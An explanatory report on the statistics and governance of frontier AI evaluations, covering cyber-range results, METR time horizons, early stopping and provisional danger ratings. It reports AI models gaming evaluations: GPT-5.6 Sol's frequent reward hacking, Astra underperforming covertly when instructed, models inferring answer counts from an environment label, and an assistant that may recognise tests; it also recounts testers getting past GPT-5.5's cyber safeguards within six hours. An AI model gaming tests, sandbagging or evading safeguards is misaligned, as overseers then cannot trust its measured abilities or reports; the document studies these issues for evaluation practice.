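The rise from 3 to 6 successes between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints is also weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. By Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small counts, a gap at least this wide would arise about 37 per cent of the time if both checkpoints had the same true success rate. There is further evidence from Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which the first checkpoint could not complete and the newer one completed in 3 of 10 attempts. But if the first checkpoint also had ten attempts, its failures would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 26 per cent.

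Failures by other models rule out even less. AISI ran Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex only five times each at the full budget of 100 million tokens, and none completed The Last Ones. Five failures in five runs put the upper bound on a model's true success rate at 45 per cent. The number of completed steps gives a better idea of how close a model came. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A model that usually stops halfway probably has a success rate well below that upper bound.

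More attempts on the same range would narrow these intervals but would reveal little about other networks. AISI had only two ranges, both without active defenders. On shorter expert-level hacking tasks, The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. AISI's earlier report put Mythos Preview at 73 per cent, so its published estimate changed by more than the gap between the two models.

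Even the bottom of the interval matters if an attacker can try repeatedly. At a success rate of 7 per cent per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about half, and one success takes about 15 attempts on average. At 65 per cent, the top of the interval, it takes fewer than two. Whether 15 attempts would deter an attacker depends on the cost of each attempt, and OpenAI recommends that evaluators consider the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate.

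### When testers search and find nothing

Testers looking for a way past a safeguard usually count hours instead of runs. Suppose they make discoveries at an average rate of r per hour, however long they have already searched. The probability of finding nothing in T hours is then e^(−rT). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound on r of about 3/T. If a team searches for 40 hours without success, the rate could still be as high as 0.075 per hour, or about one discovery every 13 hours.

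At that rate, a second 40-hour search would have a 1 − e^(−3), or 95 per cent, chance of success. A clean search therefore cannot rule out that someone else with the same skills and time would be very likely to succeed. The upper limit is lower for shorter searches, at 26 per cent for one a tenth as long and 3 per cent for one a hundredth as long. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a 40-hour search has at most a 10 per cent chance of success, testers would need about 1,140 hours without a discovery.

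The 95 per cent figure is a limit, not a forecast. An evaluator who began by treating all discovery rates as equally plausible would put the chance of success in the second search at 50 per cent. An evaluator with good reason to think the safeguard is strong would put it lower, but that confidence would come from other evidence, not from the search.

In real searches, testers rarely find flaws at a constant rate. The Decoder reports that AISI's testers took six hours to develop a method that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. If the testers built on what they had learned each hour, their chance of success was much lower in the first hour than in the sixth. A team that stopped after two hours would have reported finding no such method. OpenAI later updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version.

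Even with a constant rate, one success after six hours would be weak evidence of how long the next search would take. The exact 95 per cent interval for the average search time runs from under 2 hours to more than 230.

The rate can also fall, because testers usually try their best ideas early. Later hours are then less productive for the same team, but this decline doesn't apply to a newcomer with a different idea. Ten people searching for four hours each may repeat each other's attempts and learn less than one person would in 40 hours, or they may bring ten different skills and learn more. Query limits, new tools and changes to the model also affect the rate. An evaluator who reports "40 hours, nothing found" should therefore add who searched, on which version and with what tools, and whether they still had ideas to try when access ended.

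### Rules for stopping early

An agreed deadline is a fairly harmless way to end a test, because nobody chooses it by looking at the results. The usual intervals become less reliable when testers stop as soon as they have seen enough. For instance, an evaluator who planned ten runs and got three successes has an interval of 7 to 65 per cent. If the evaluator had instead planned to stop at the third success, and it came on the tenth run, the same counts would give an exact interval of 7 to 60 per cent. The distortion can be larger if a team adds runs only after results it dislikes.

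In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) proposes a Bayesian rule for ending tests early. His software, optstop, starts with a statistical model of how a system's performance varies between test questions and updates it as results arrive. It then calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the true score with a stated probability if the model is right. Testing stops when the interval is narrower than a chosen width, or when more data no longer narrows it much. In principle, this avoids the problem of the two evaluators, because a Bayesian result depends on the data and the starting assumptions, not on why testing stopped.

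Pilditch tried the rule in nine settings, each with about 200 questions and ten repetitions. He completed every planned run and compared the full score with the score at the point where the software would have stopped. The two scores differed by 0.006 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Stopping early would have skipped between 57 and 97 per cent of the runs, but shorter evaluations offer smaller savings.

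Early stopping is most dangerous when success is rare, because low scores quickly produce a narrow interval. Scores were low in the setting where the software saved the most. If the estimated success rate falls below 1 per cent, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, so a target of 5 percentage points effectively becomes 1 point. By the simple formula for clean runs, that takes about 300 runs instead of 60. None of the nine settings had a score low enough to trigger this safeguard, so Pilditch tested it separately.

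The rule also requires the questions to appear in random order and the results within each group to be statistically interchangeable. In one of his simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 94 per cent of the time did so only about 80 per cent of the time. The method is therefore better for showing where extra runs would help than for ruling out a rare danger.

Simpler rules can do more harm. AISI's *Early Stopping*, a guide to a feature of its evaluation software, suggests no longer repeating a question once the answers are consistently right or wrong. This saves time on ordinary benchmarks, but if a model can do something dangerous in 10 per cent of attempts, stopping when the first five attempts fail will miss it 59 per cent of the time.

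Other researchers save time by choosing better questions. Pilditch cites 2025 work by Li and colleagues that cut the number of test items by up to 90 per cent and a 2026 paper by Balkır and colleagues that applies a similar method to continuous scores. These methods usually need a bank of questions whose difficulty researchers have already measured, and evaluators may not have one for a new danger.

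### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

*Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) describes a case where the main uncertainty came from how to score the runs. As with GPT-5.4, METR estimated the model's time horizon, here the task length at which it should succeed half the time. METR runs a model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve of success against task length and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent.

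GPT-5.6 Sol often engaged in reward hacking, which METR calls "cheating" here. METR detected it more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
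| Leave them out | about 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none stated |

Each way of handling runs in which a model cheated can mislead. The model might have solved the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model did not do. When METR left these runs out, it had no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

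METR considered none of the values a robust measurement, because the result depended too heavily on which runs it identified as cheating and how it treated them, and because the highest value was far beyond the range its tasks could measure. The confidence interval around 11.3 hours does not account for this dependence, since it covers only the uncertainty that remains once METR has chosen to count cheating as failure. Its upper limit of 40 hours is well below the estimate METR got by leaving the cheating runs out. The highest value for GPT-5.6 Sol was more than 20 times the lowest, whereas counting cheating as failure had roughly halved the estimate for GPT-5.4.

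METR nevertheless concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It based this on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both are reasonable evidence, but OpenAI, the model's developer, supplied the scores, and the model could be an exception to the trend.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* (2026) notes that the standard method would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. If METR had published only that figure, it would have followed its usual rule but given readers a false impression of precision. Reporting several values is better than reporting one when they differ because of a choice of method that more data would not settle. Readers can then see whether that choice would change their own decision.

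Scores from different set-ups may also be useful for different purposes. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models must work out the rules of unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent in one that let it keep its reasoning between moves. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* (2026) explains that the standard version removes that memory so that models from different companies compete on equal terms. The lower score is better for comparing models, and the higher one for judging what Astra can do. An average of the two would describe neither set-up. When several scores are published, people can quote whichever suits them, so each score needs to appear with the conditions that produced it.

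### What "at least 16 hours" means

METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview, at least 16 hours, is a minimum. METR added an early version of the model to its public chart on 8 May 2026, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Because the true value could be 17 hours or 170, nobody can use the figure to calculate how fast capabilities are growing, or to tell whether Mythos Preview is ahead of another model near the same limit. The hours measure how long the tasks take people, not how long the model can work unattended. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

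Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs both tasks a model can solve and tasks it cannot. Failures on hard tasks set the upper limit. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left too few failures to locate that limit well. The values that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) took from METR's data file in October show this effect.

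| Model | 50% time horizon, with 95% interval | 80% time horizon, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

The upper end of the interval around the 50 per cent horizon is about twice the estimate for Opus 4.5 and five times the estimate for Opus 4.6. The 80 per cent horizon, the task length at which a model is expected to succeed four times in five, is still within the range of the tasks. On that measure, Opus 4.6 is hardly ahead of GPT-5.2, although its 50 per cent horizon is twice as long. Reporting both horizons helps readers see how much of an apparent jump depends on the hardest tasks.

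AISI's shorter hacking tasks have the same weakness. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps the cap partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon.

Harder tasks would restore an upper limit, but they take time to build and to test on people, and AISI has few human timings for its longest tasks. A new set of tasks can also change earlier results. When METR (2026) changed its task suite and testing software in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, although the models were the same. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also described those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

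### Why capability scores are usually lower bounds

A model that completes a task under fair conditions can do that task, but a failure may only mean that the evaluator used a poor prompt, gave the model unsuitable tools or stopped it too soon. These mistakes are more likely in short evaluations, because testers have little time to learn how a new model works best.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges when the surrounding software condensed earlier work while keeping the important details available. An evaluator without that feature would have measured a weaker system. AISI's earlier hacking exercise showed that computing budgets have a similar effect. Mythos Preview, too, was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) warns that fixed budgets can lead evaluators to systematically underestimate what AI agents can do, especially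 newer ones.

An evaluator can report how a model's score changes with the resources it uses, instead of reporting a single score. In a July note on measuring ability, METR (2026) treats the score as varying with the money, time or tokens used. If the score has levelled off by the end of the test, more computing of the same kind would probably add little, but if it is still rising, the last score is a lower bound. The evaluator can then compare the resources used in the test with those available to a serious attacker.

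When evaluators have time for only one measurement, they need to state its conditions along with the result. AISI gives example wording for its time horizons: in its set-up, with 2.5 million tokens per task, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided they resemble those in its suite. Readers could easily mistake a shorter version, "Sonnet 4.5 has a cyber time horizon of 16 minutes", for the most the model can do.

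A model can also fail a test at a step that doesn't involve the ability the test is named for. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of Cooling Tower, so AISI could not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A newer checkpoint of the same model later succeeded, so a lower bound needs to come with a version and a date as well as a budget.

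Cheating, leaked answers and faulty scoring can raise a result, so an evaluator has to check for them before calling it a lower bound. Even a genuine success may overstate what a model could do elsewhere. AISI's ranges had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. METR believes it probably overestimates how long its tasks take human experts, because the people it timed knew less about each task than someone who does such work every day. It also found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when it was scored automatically.

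## Provisional ratings when a danger threshold cannot be ruled out

A short evaluation may not show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, but the developer still has to release it with one definite set of safeguards. The developer can give the model a provisional rating, which treats it as having crossed the threshold, and change the rating if better evidence arrives.

### How the rule works

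OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model is at High if it could meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known threat. It is at Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could create a regulated or new threat without human intervention. OpenAI must have safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development as well. The thresholds concern "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

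A developer that uses provisional ratings goes through six steps:

1. It defines the threshold and chooses tests that indicate whether a model is near it.
2. It runs the tests and decides whether the results rule out that the model is over the threshold.
3. If they do not, it treats the model as over the threshold.
4. It applies the safeguards that its policy requires at that level.
5. It keeps testing, if possible with methods that can settle the question.
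6. It confirms the rating, lowers it or leaves it provisional.

Treating an unclear result as a finding of danger reverses the usual burden of proof. If developers added safeguards only after proving that a model was dangerous, a short or weak test would favour release without safeguards. With provisional ratings, a weak test leaves the safeguards in place, and a developer that finds them burdensome has a reason to test better. But the rule only helps if the developer admits that its tests were inconclusive.

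Even a low score may be inconclusive, because the model may have underperformed on purpose. In tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), staff instructed Astra to underperform covertly, and OpenAI concluded that its staff probably could not detect this reliably. These tests show what Astra can do when instructed, but they don't show that it held back in its capability tests. For models that might hold back, OpenAI's framework calls for either a test method that overcomes the problem or a conservative upper bound on the model's true score.

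### High ratings in biology and cybersecurity

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. The company had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called its decision precautionary. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who said that releasing the model without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, and set up systems to flag suspicious requests for expert review.

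The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* praised the decision as an example for other developers. OpenAI repeated the rating, with almost the same explanation, when it released GPT-5.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the first High rating in cybersecurity to February 2026. OpenAI gave the rating to GPT-5.3-Codex, a model built for programming, again as a precaution. Success rates in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden text, had already risen from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent in November, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*.

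A model is rated High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out cyberattacks at scale. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the company studied past attacks that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding serious flaws that an attacker could exploit, automating a whole attack, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It tests models for these skills. A clear failure on one of the tests is a reason to rule out High. Success on all of them is weaker evidence that a model is High, because a real target may have defences that the tests lack.

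GPT-5.5 Instant also shows how a developer can build a margin into a rating. OpenAI planned to offer the model at a low setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. But it ran the cybersecurity tests at a much higher setting. The model's scores closely matched those of GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI already treated as High, so OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 Instant the same rating. It was still much weaker than GPT-5.5 Thinking, especially on long tasks. The rating therefore reflects what the model might do at full effort, which is probably more than users can get from it.

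### Astra between 7 August and 1 September

In early August 2026, OpenAI's internal tests of Astra showed large advances in programming and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical. A model is at Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human intervention.
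- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at Critical until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level. On 7 August, OpenAI paused only those internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place. The partial pause is compatible with the framework if OpenAI had already specified the Critical safeguards and standards. The announcement lists new controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, but leaves open whether they amount to those standards.

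| Date in 2026 | Rating | Work restricted or resumed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Critical not ruled out | OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet the stricter controls and began monitoring all use of Astra with tools |
| 18 August | Critical not ruled out | A significant number of workloads were still paused, and the largest planned training run was on hold |
| 28 August | Critical not ruled out | OpenAI restarted the large training run |
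| 1 September | Critical | Some smaller experimental training runs were still on hold |
| 3 September | Critical | OpenAI released Astra, with tighter limits on advanced cyber work |

The attack on Hugging Face was also a reason for these restrictions. Astra took no part in it, but OpenAI halted some training for two weeks afterwards, including some of Astra's. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. The large run that OpenAI held back until 28 August was for future versions of Astra. These accounts therefore don't show how much of the delay the rating alone caused.

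One change clearly followed from the rating. OpenAI already required monitoring for training and evaluations with tools if a model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August it extended this to everything Astra did with tools. The monitoring system pages staff if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI therefore takes precautions when it cannot rule out danger, for single alarms as well as whole models.

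### The evidence that settled Astra's rating

OpenAI had more evidence by 1 September, though some of the highest scores were among the least informative. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. But the flaws were public, and OpenAI saw signs that the model remembered some of them. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded with a different one that it recalled. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

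The most direct evidence came from tests on widely used, well-protected software. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety and checked its results, but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to try again on the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user account and took full control of an operating system within 12 hours.

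The browser test shows how a deadline can change an evaluation's result. An evaluation that stopped after a day would have ended without a success. One that stopped after 30 hours would have produced an open finding, because it took 41 hours to learn whether the attack worked against the full protections.

The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges to find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found previously unknown flaws affecting browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

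Irregular's result does not refute OpenAI's, because Irregular's tests give only a lower bound on what Astra can do, and OpenAI let the model run up to 64 assistant agents at once. But the threshold requires exploits of all severity levels in "many" well-protected systems, and how many count as "many" is a matter of judgement. OpenAI gives details of its success against one browser and one operating system. The evidence published in September is much stronger than what OpenAI disclosed on 7 August, but the final rating still depended partly on how the company interpreted its own threshold.

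Confirming the Critical rating changed what OpenAI said about the model more than how it treated the model. The stricter controls had already been in force for weeks, and OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release on the same day it assigned the rating. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may mistakenly slow or stop users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

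### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic used a similar rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These were for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled out this capability in earlier models but could no longer do so for Claude Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. It described the protections as precautionary and provisional, and ruled out a need for the next level, ASL-4.

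Anthropic now has separate thresholds for significant help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and help with novel ones (CB-2). It treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. OpenAI similarly treats Astra as High but not Critical in biology. Both developers accept doubt about whether their models reach the lower threshold and apply that threshold's safeguards, but they still have to rule out the higher one.

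Google DeepMind tries to act before a model reaches a capability threshold, which it calls a critical capability level. It sets an alert level below each threshold and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model reaches the alert level. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert level for help with cyberattacks but not the critical capability level. It responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

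An alert gives a developer time to prepare without treating the model as dangerous yet. But this works only if the gap between the alert level and the danger threshold is larger than the progress a model can make between tests. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 15 per cent of Irregular's 226 challenges, and the newer Astra solved 38 per cent. If a developer had set its alert at 20 per cent and its threshold at 30, Sol would have been below both and Astra above both, so the developer would have had no warning. A provisional rating is useful here because it still applies if a model passes the alert and nobody can show that it stayed below the threshold.

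### When precaution pays

Whether a developer should act before it has proof depends on the cost of the safeguards and the harm they might prevent. Let p be the probability that a model is over the threshold, H the expected harm if it is over the threshold and has no extra safeguards, r the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and C the cost of the safeguards.

Without the safeguards, the expected loss is pH. With them, it is C + p(1 − r)H, because the developer pays the cost and some harm remains. The second amount is smaller when C is less than prH. Precaution therefore pays when:

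p > C/(rH)

Suppose the safeguards cost $1 billion and would avert half of a $200 billion harm, which is within OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The break-even probability, C/(rH), is then 1/(0.5 × 200), or 1 per cent. At a probability of 2 per cent, the expected loss is $4 billion without the safeguards and $3 billion with them, including their cost. The developer should therefore apply them even though it is 98 per cent sure that the model is below the threshold.

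The answer is sensitive to each number.

| Assumption changed | Precaution pays above |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Safeguards avert a tenth of the harm instead of half | 5% |
| Safeguards cost 5 instead of 1 | 5% |
| Expected harm is 20 instead of 200 | 10% |
| Expected harm is 2 instead of 200 | never |

The last two rows matter because a model over the threshold may not cause a catastrophe. Someone has to want to misuse it and succeed, or the model has to act harmfully by itself. If a harm of 200 would follow in only one case in a hundred, the expected harm is 2. The safeguards then avert at most 1, which is equal to the burden they impose. People who agree about a model's abilities can therefore still disagree about precaution, because they expect those abilities to lead to different outcomes.

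The formula also gives "ruling out" a practical meaning, since more testing can justify removing the safeguards only if it brings p below C/(rH). Suppose evaluators start with a probability of 10 per cent. Their test detects the dangerous ability in 80 per cent of models that have it and gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of those that do not. If the test finds nothing, the probability falls to about 2.4 per cent:

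(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.024

This result is reassuring, but the probability is still above the 1 per cent at which precaution is worthwhile in the first example. A second clean test of the same quality would lower it to about 0.5 per cent, and the developer could drop the safeguards. That calculation assumes that the two tests fail for unrelated reasons. If the model deliberately underperformed in the first test, it might do so again in the second, and a second clean result would hardly lower the probability.

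A provisional rating lasts only until better evidence arrives, so the relevant drawbacks and harms are those that occur during the waiting period, which was 25 days for Astra. A developer might reasonably accept restrictions for a month that it would reject if they were permanent, especially if it expects the next test to settle the question.

Developers do not publish the numbers that would let outsiders repeat this calculation for a real model. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 per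 cent. The review covers companies' written commitments, so a company may make such estimates privately.

OpenAI has published figures that bear on costs and benefits. It estimates that its new monitoring uses computing equal to about 20 per cent of the computing it monitors. SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9 per cent of the biology requests it was meant to refuse, compared with 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also allowed 95.3 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 99 per cent for Sol. None of these figures is a value for C or r. A refusal prevents harm only if the request would have contributed to harm, and the value of a blocked harmless request depends on what the user needed it for.

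### Ratings that stay provisional

OpenAI settled Astra's cybersecurity rating in 25 days, but nearly 14 months after ChatGPT agent, its High rating in biology was still a precaution. This is partly because evaluators can test cybersecurity directly, by giving a model real software on an isolated computer and seeing whether it breaks in. They can't let a novice try to make a biological weapon, so they need substitutes, such as written questions about laboratory problems or wet-lab uplift studies, which compare how well people do safe laboratory work with and without a model's help.

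Wet-lab studies are slow, and a newer model may replace the one under study before they finish. Results from the older model can more easily confirm the newer model's rating than lower it. If the older model gave novices meaningful help, a more capable successor probably would too, but the successor might help even if the older model did not. OpenAI acknowledges that further wet-lab studies could change its conclusion about Astra, but to justify a lower rating they would have to use Astra or a model at least as capable.

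The longer a rating stays provisional, the more easily readers can mistake it for a confirmed one. OpenAI's wording varies with the strength of its evidence.

| Model and area | OpenAI's wording | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant, AI self-improvement | no "plausible chance" of reaching High | Ruled out |
| ChatGPT agent, biology | "precautionary approach" | Provisional |
| Astra, cybersecurity, 7 August | "cannot rule out" Critical | Provisional |
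| Astra, cybersecurity, 1 September | "meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold" | Confirmed |
| Astra, biology | "precautionarily treated as High" | Provisional |

The Astra system card is inconsistent about how firm its High rating in biology and chemistry is. Its summary of the ratings says OpenAI determined that Astra "reaches" High, while the detailed section calls the rating precautionary and open to change. Someone who read only the summary would think OpenAI had confirmed the rating.

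None of the provisional ratings described here has since been lowered. Some later ratings that look like changes apply to different models. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper models in Astra's family, as High in cybersecurity, but it has not lowered Astra's Critical rating. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI raised its classification from High to Critical, but the High rating belonged to an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Cyber.

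The absence of lowered ratings doesn't show that every precaution was justified. Models have become more capable, so many ratings might have been right by the time anyone could check them. Developers also have little reason to settle a question if the answer wouldn't change what they do. If OpenAI would keep its biology safeguards either way, an expensive study of whether Astra is at High would be less useful to the company than a study of the next threshold. The Astra study would still be useful to others, including biologists whose requests the model refuses and policymakers who want to know how much it can help novices.

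OpenAI can also reduce a rating's effect on legitimate users without lowering the rating. It gives vetted biology organisations access to answers that other users do not get, and runs a similar programme for cybersecurity called Daybreak. In one set of tasks, Astra had to produce working demonstrations that a software flaw was exploitable, which defenders use to decide what to repair first. It completed 2.4 per cent of these tasks with its ordinary safeguards and 92 per cent with the Daybreak access tier for defenders. Legitimate researchers who do not qualify for these exceptions still face the full restrictions imposed because of the uncertainty.

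### Weak tests behind a cautious rating

A developer that applies safeguards despite unclear results may feel less pressure to improve its tests. OpenAI's biology ratings give some grounds for this concern. For Astra, OpenAI compared four test scores with marks based on human experts' performance.

| Test | Mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
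| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as successes because the model might have known the answer, which gives a conservative upper bound on its ability. Scored this way, Astra was above three of the four marks, but it passed the multiple-choice test only because its refusals counted as successes. OpenAI believes that this test and the one on unpublished procedures may no longer distinguish well between strong models, and it is considering retiring both.

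Faults like these do little damage while OpenAI keeps the High safeguards in place, but they would matter more if the company used the same tests to justify removing those safeguards. The rating also seems to depend on more than how many marks a model passes. GPT-5.5 Instant scored below the expert marks on both tests of laboratory procedures, and OpenAI still treated it as High.

The more serious risk is at the next threshold, Critical, where a misleadingly low score could lead OpenAI to leave out safeguards that a model needs. OpenAI used four tests of biological design and prediction, three of them new, to decide whether Astra had reached Critical in biology. Astra scored below the cutoff on all four, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. OpenAI had set several of the cutoffs with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts. It described the cutoffs as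 preliminary and expected to change both them and the methods.

Astra came closest to a pass mark when predicting which variants of a virus shell would assemble properly. It scored 0.528 against a mark of 0.600, so it would have passed if the mark had been 0.5. It fell much further short of the other three marks, which makes the overall conclusion more convincing than this one result. OpenAI also ran some of these tests on a version of the model trained not to refuse, so refusals are a less likely explanation for the low scores. Even so, the company had to rule out a serious danger using tests whose pass marks it was still working out.

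An older test that OpenAI was retiring shows why such results need checking. Evaluators had not told the models how many correct answers each question had, but some interim versions inferred the number from a label in the test environment. Astra still scored zero on this test. OpenAI found the flaw by reading transcripts of the models' work, not from the scores.

### When the safeguards are already affordable

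A developer may be more willing to give a provisional rating when it already has the safeguards that rating requires. OpenAI began preparing its High safeguards for biology before it released ChatGPT agent, and described the work publicly in June 2025. Later models could use versions of the same protections. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it applied the safeguards it had built for their GPT-5.6 counterparts. Each of these later decisions probably required much less work than the first.

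Astra is the best counterexample, because OpenAI gave up development time and computing before it had confirmed the rating. The example is limited, though, because some of the delay came from the Hugging Face attack, the wait for a final rating was less than four weeks, and OpenAI then found the safeguards sufficient. We do not know whether the company would have accepted a year's delay. By November, OpenAI had set out continuing controls for research, internal use and release in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

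Critics have also questioned how firm the commitments are. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment". The Decoder reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not increase. Stelling and colleagues found similar flexibility across the industry, with phrases such as "may consider" applied to steps as important as pausing development.

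Flexible wording is understandable when nobody knows what the next model will be able to do, but it also means that outsiders cannot predict whether a developer will accept a burdensome precaution until the case arises. Biology could provide a harder case than Astra did. OpenAI is still working out which safeguards a model at Critical in biology would need, and has held a two-day workshop on the question with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists. If it could not rule out Critical for a new model before specifying those safeguards, and treated the model as over the threshold, the 2025 framework would require it to halt further development. That would be a far greater burden than any of its provisional ratings has imposed so far.

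## Outside reviewers who qualify or withhold a conclusion

A developer has to choose safeguards even when its tests are inconclusive, but an outside reviewer can accept part of a claim or decline to judge it. The wording of the review's conclusion matters because many people who rely on the review will read only that part.

### Five possible conclusions

Suppose a developer claims that its coding assistant does not hide failed tests in ordinary work and cites 300 clean sessions as evidence. A reviewer could reach any of five conclusions.

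| Conclusion | What the reviewer might have found |
|---|---|
| Agree | The sessions resemble ordinary work, and a repeat gives the same result |
| Agree with reservations (a qualified conclusion) | The claim holds for short tasks, but the developer tested no long ones |
| Agree for other reasons | The 300 sessions were too easy to show much, but the reviewer's own tests support the claim |
| Disagree | The assistant hid failures in ordinary work |
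| Give no conclusion (a withheld conclusion) | The assistant seemed to recognise the sessions as tests, so its good behaviour shows little |

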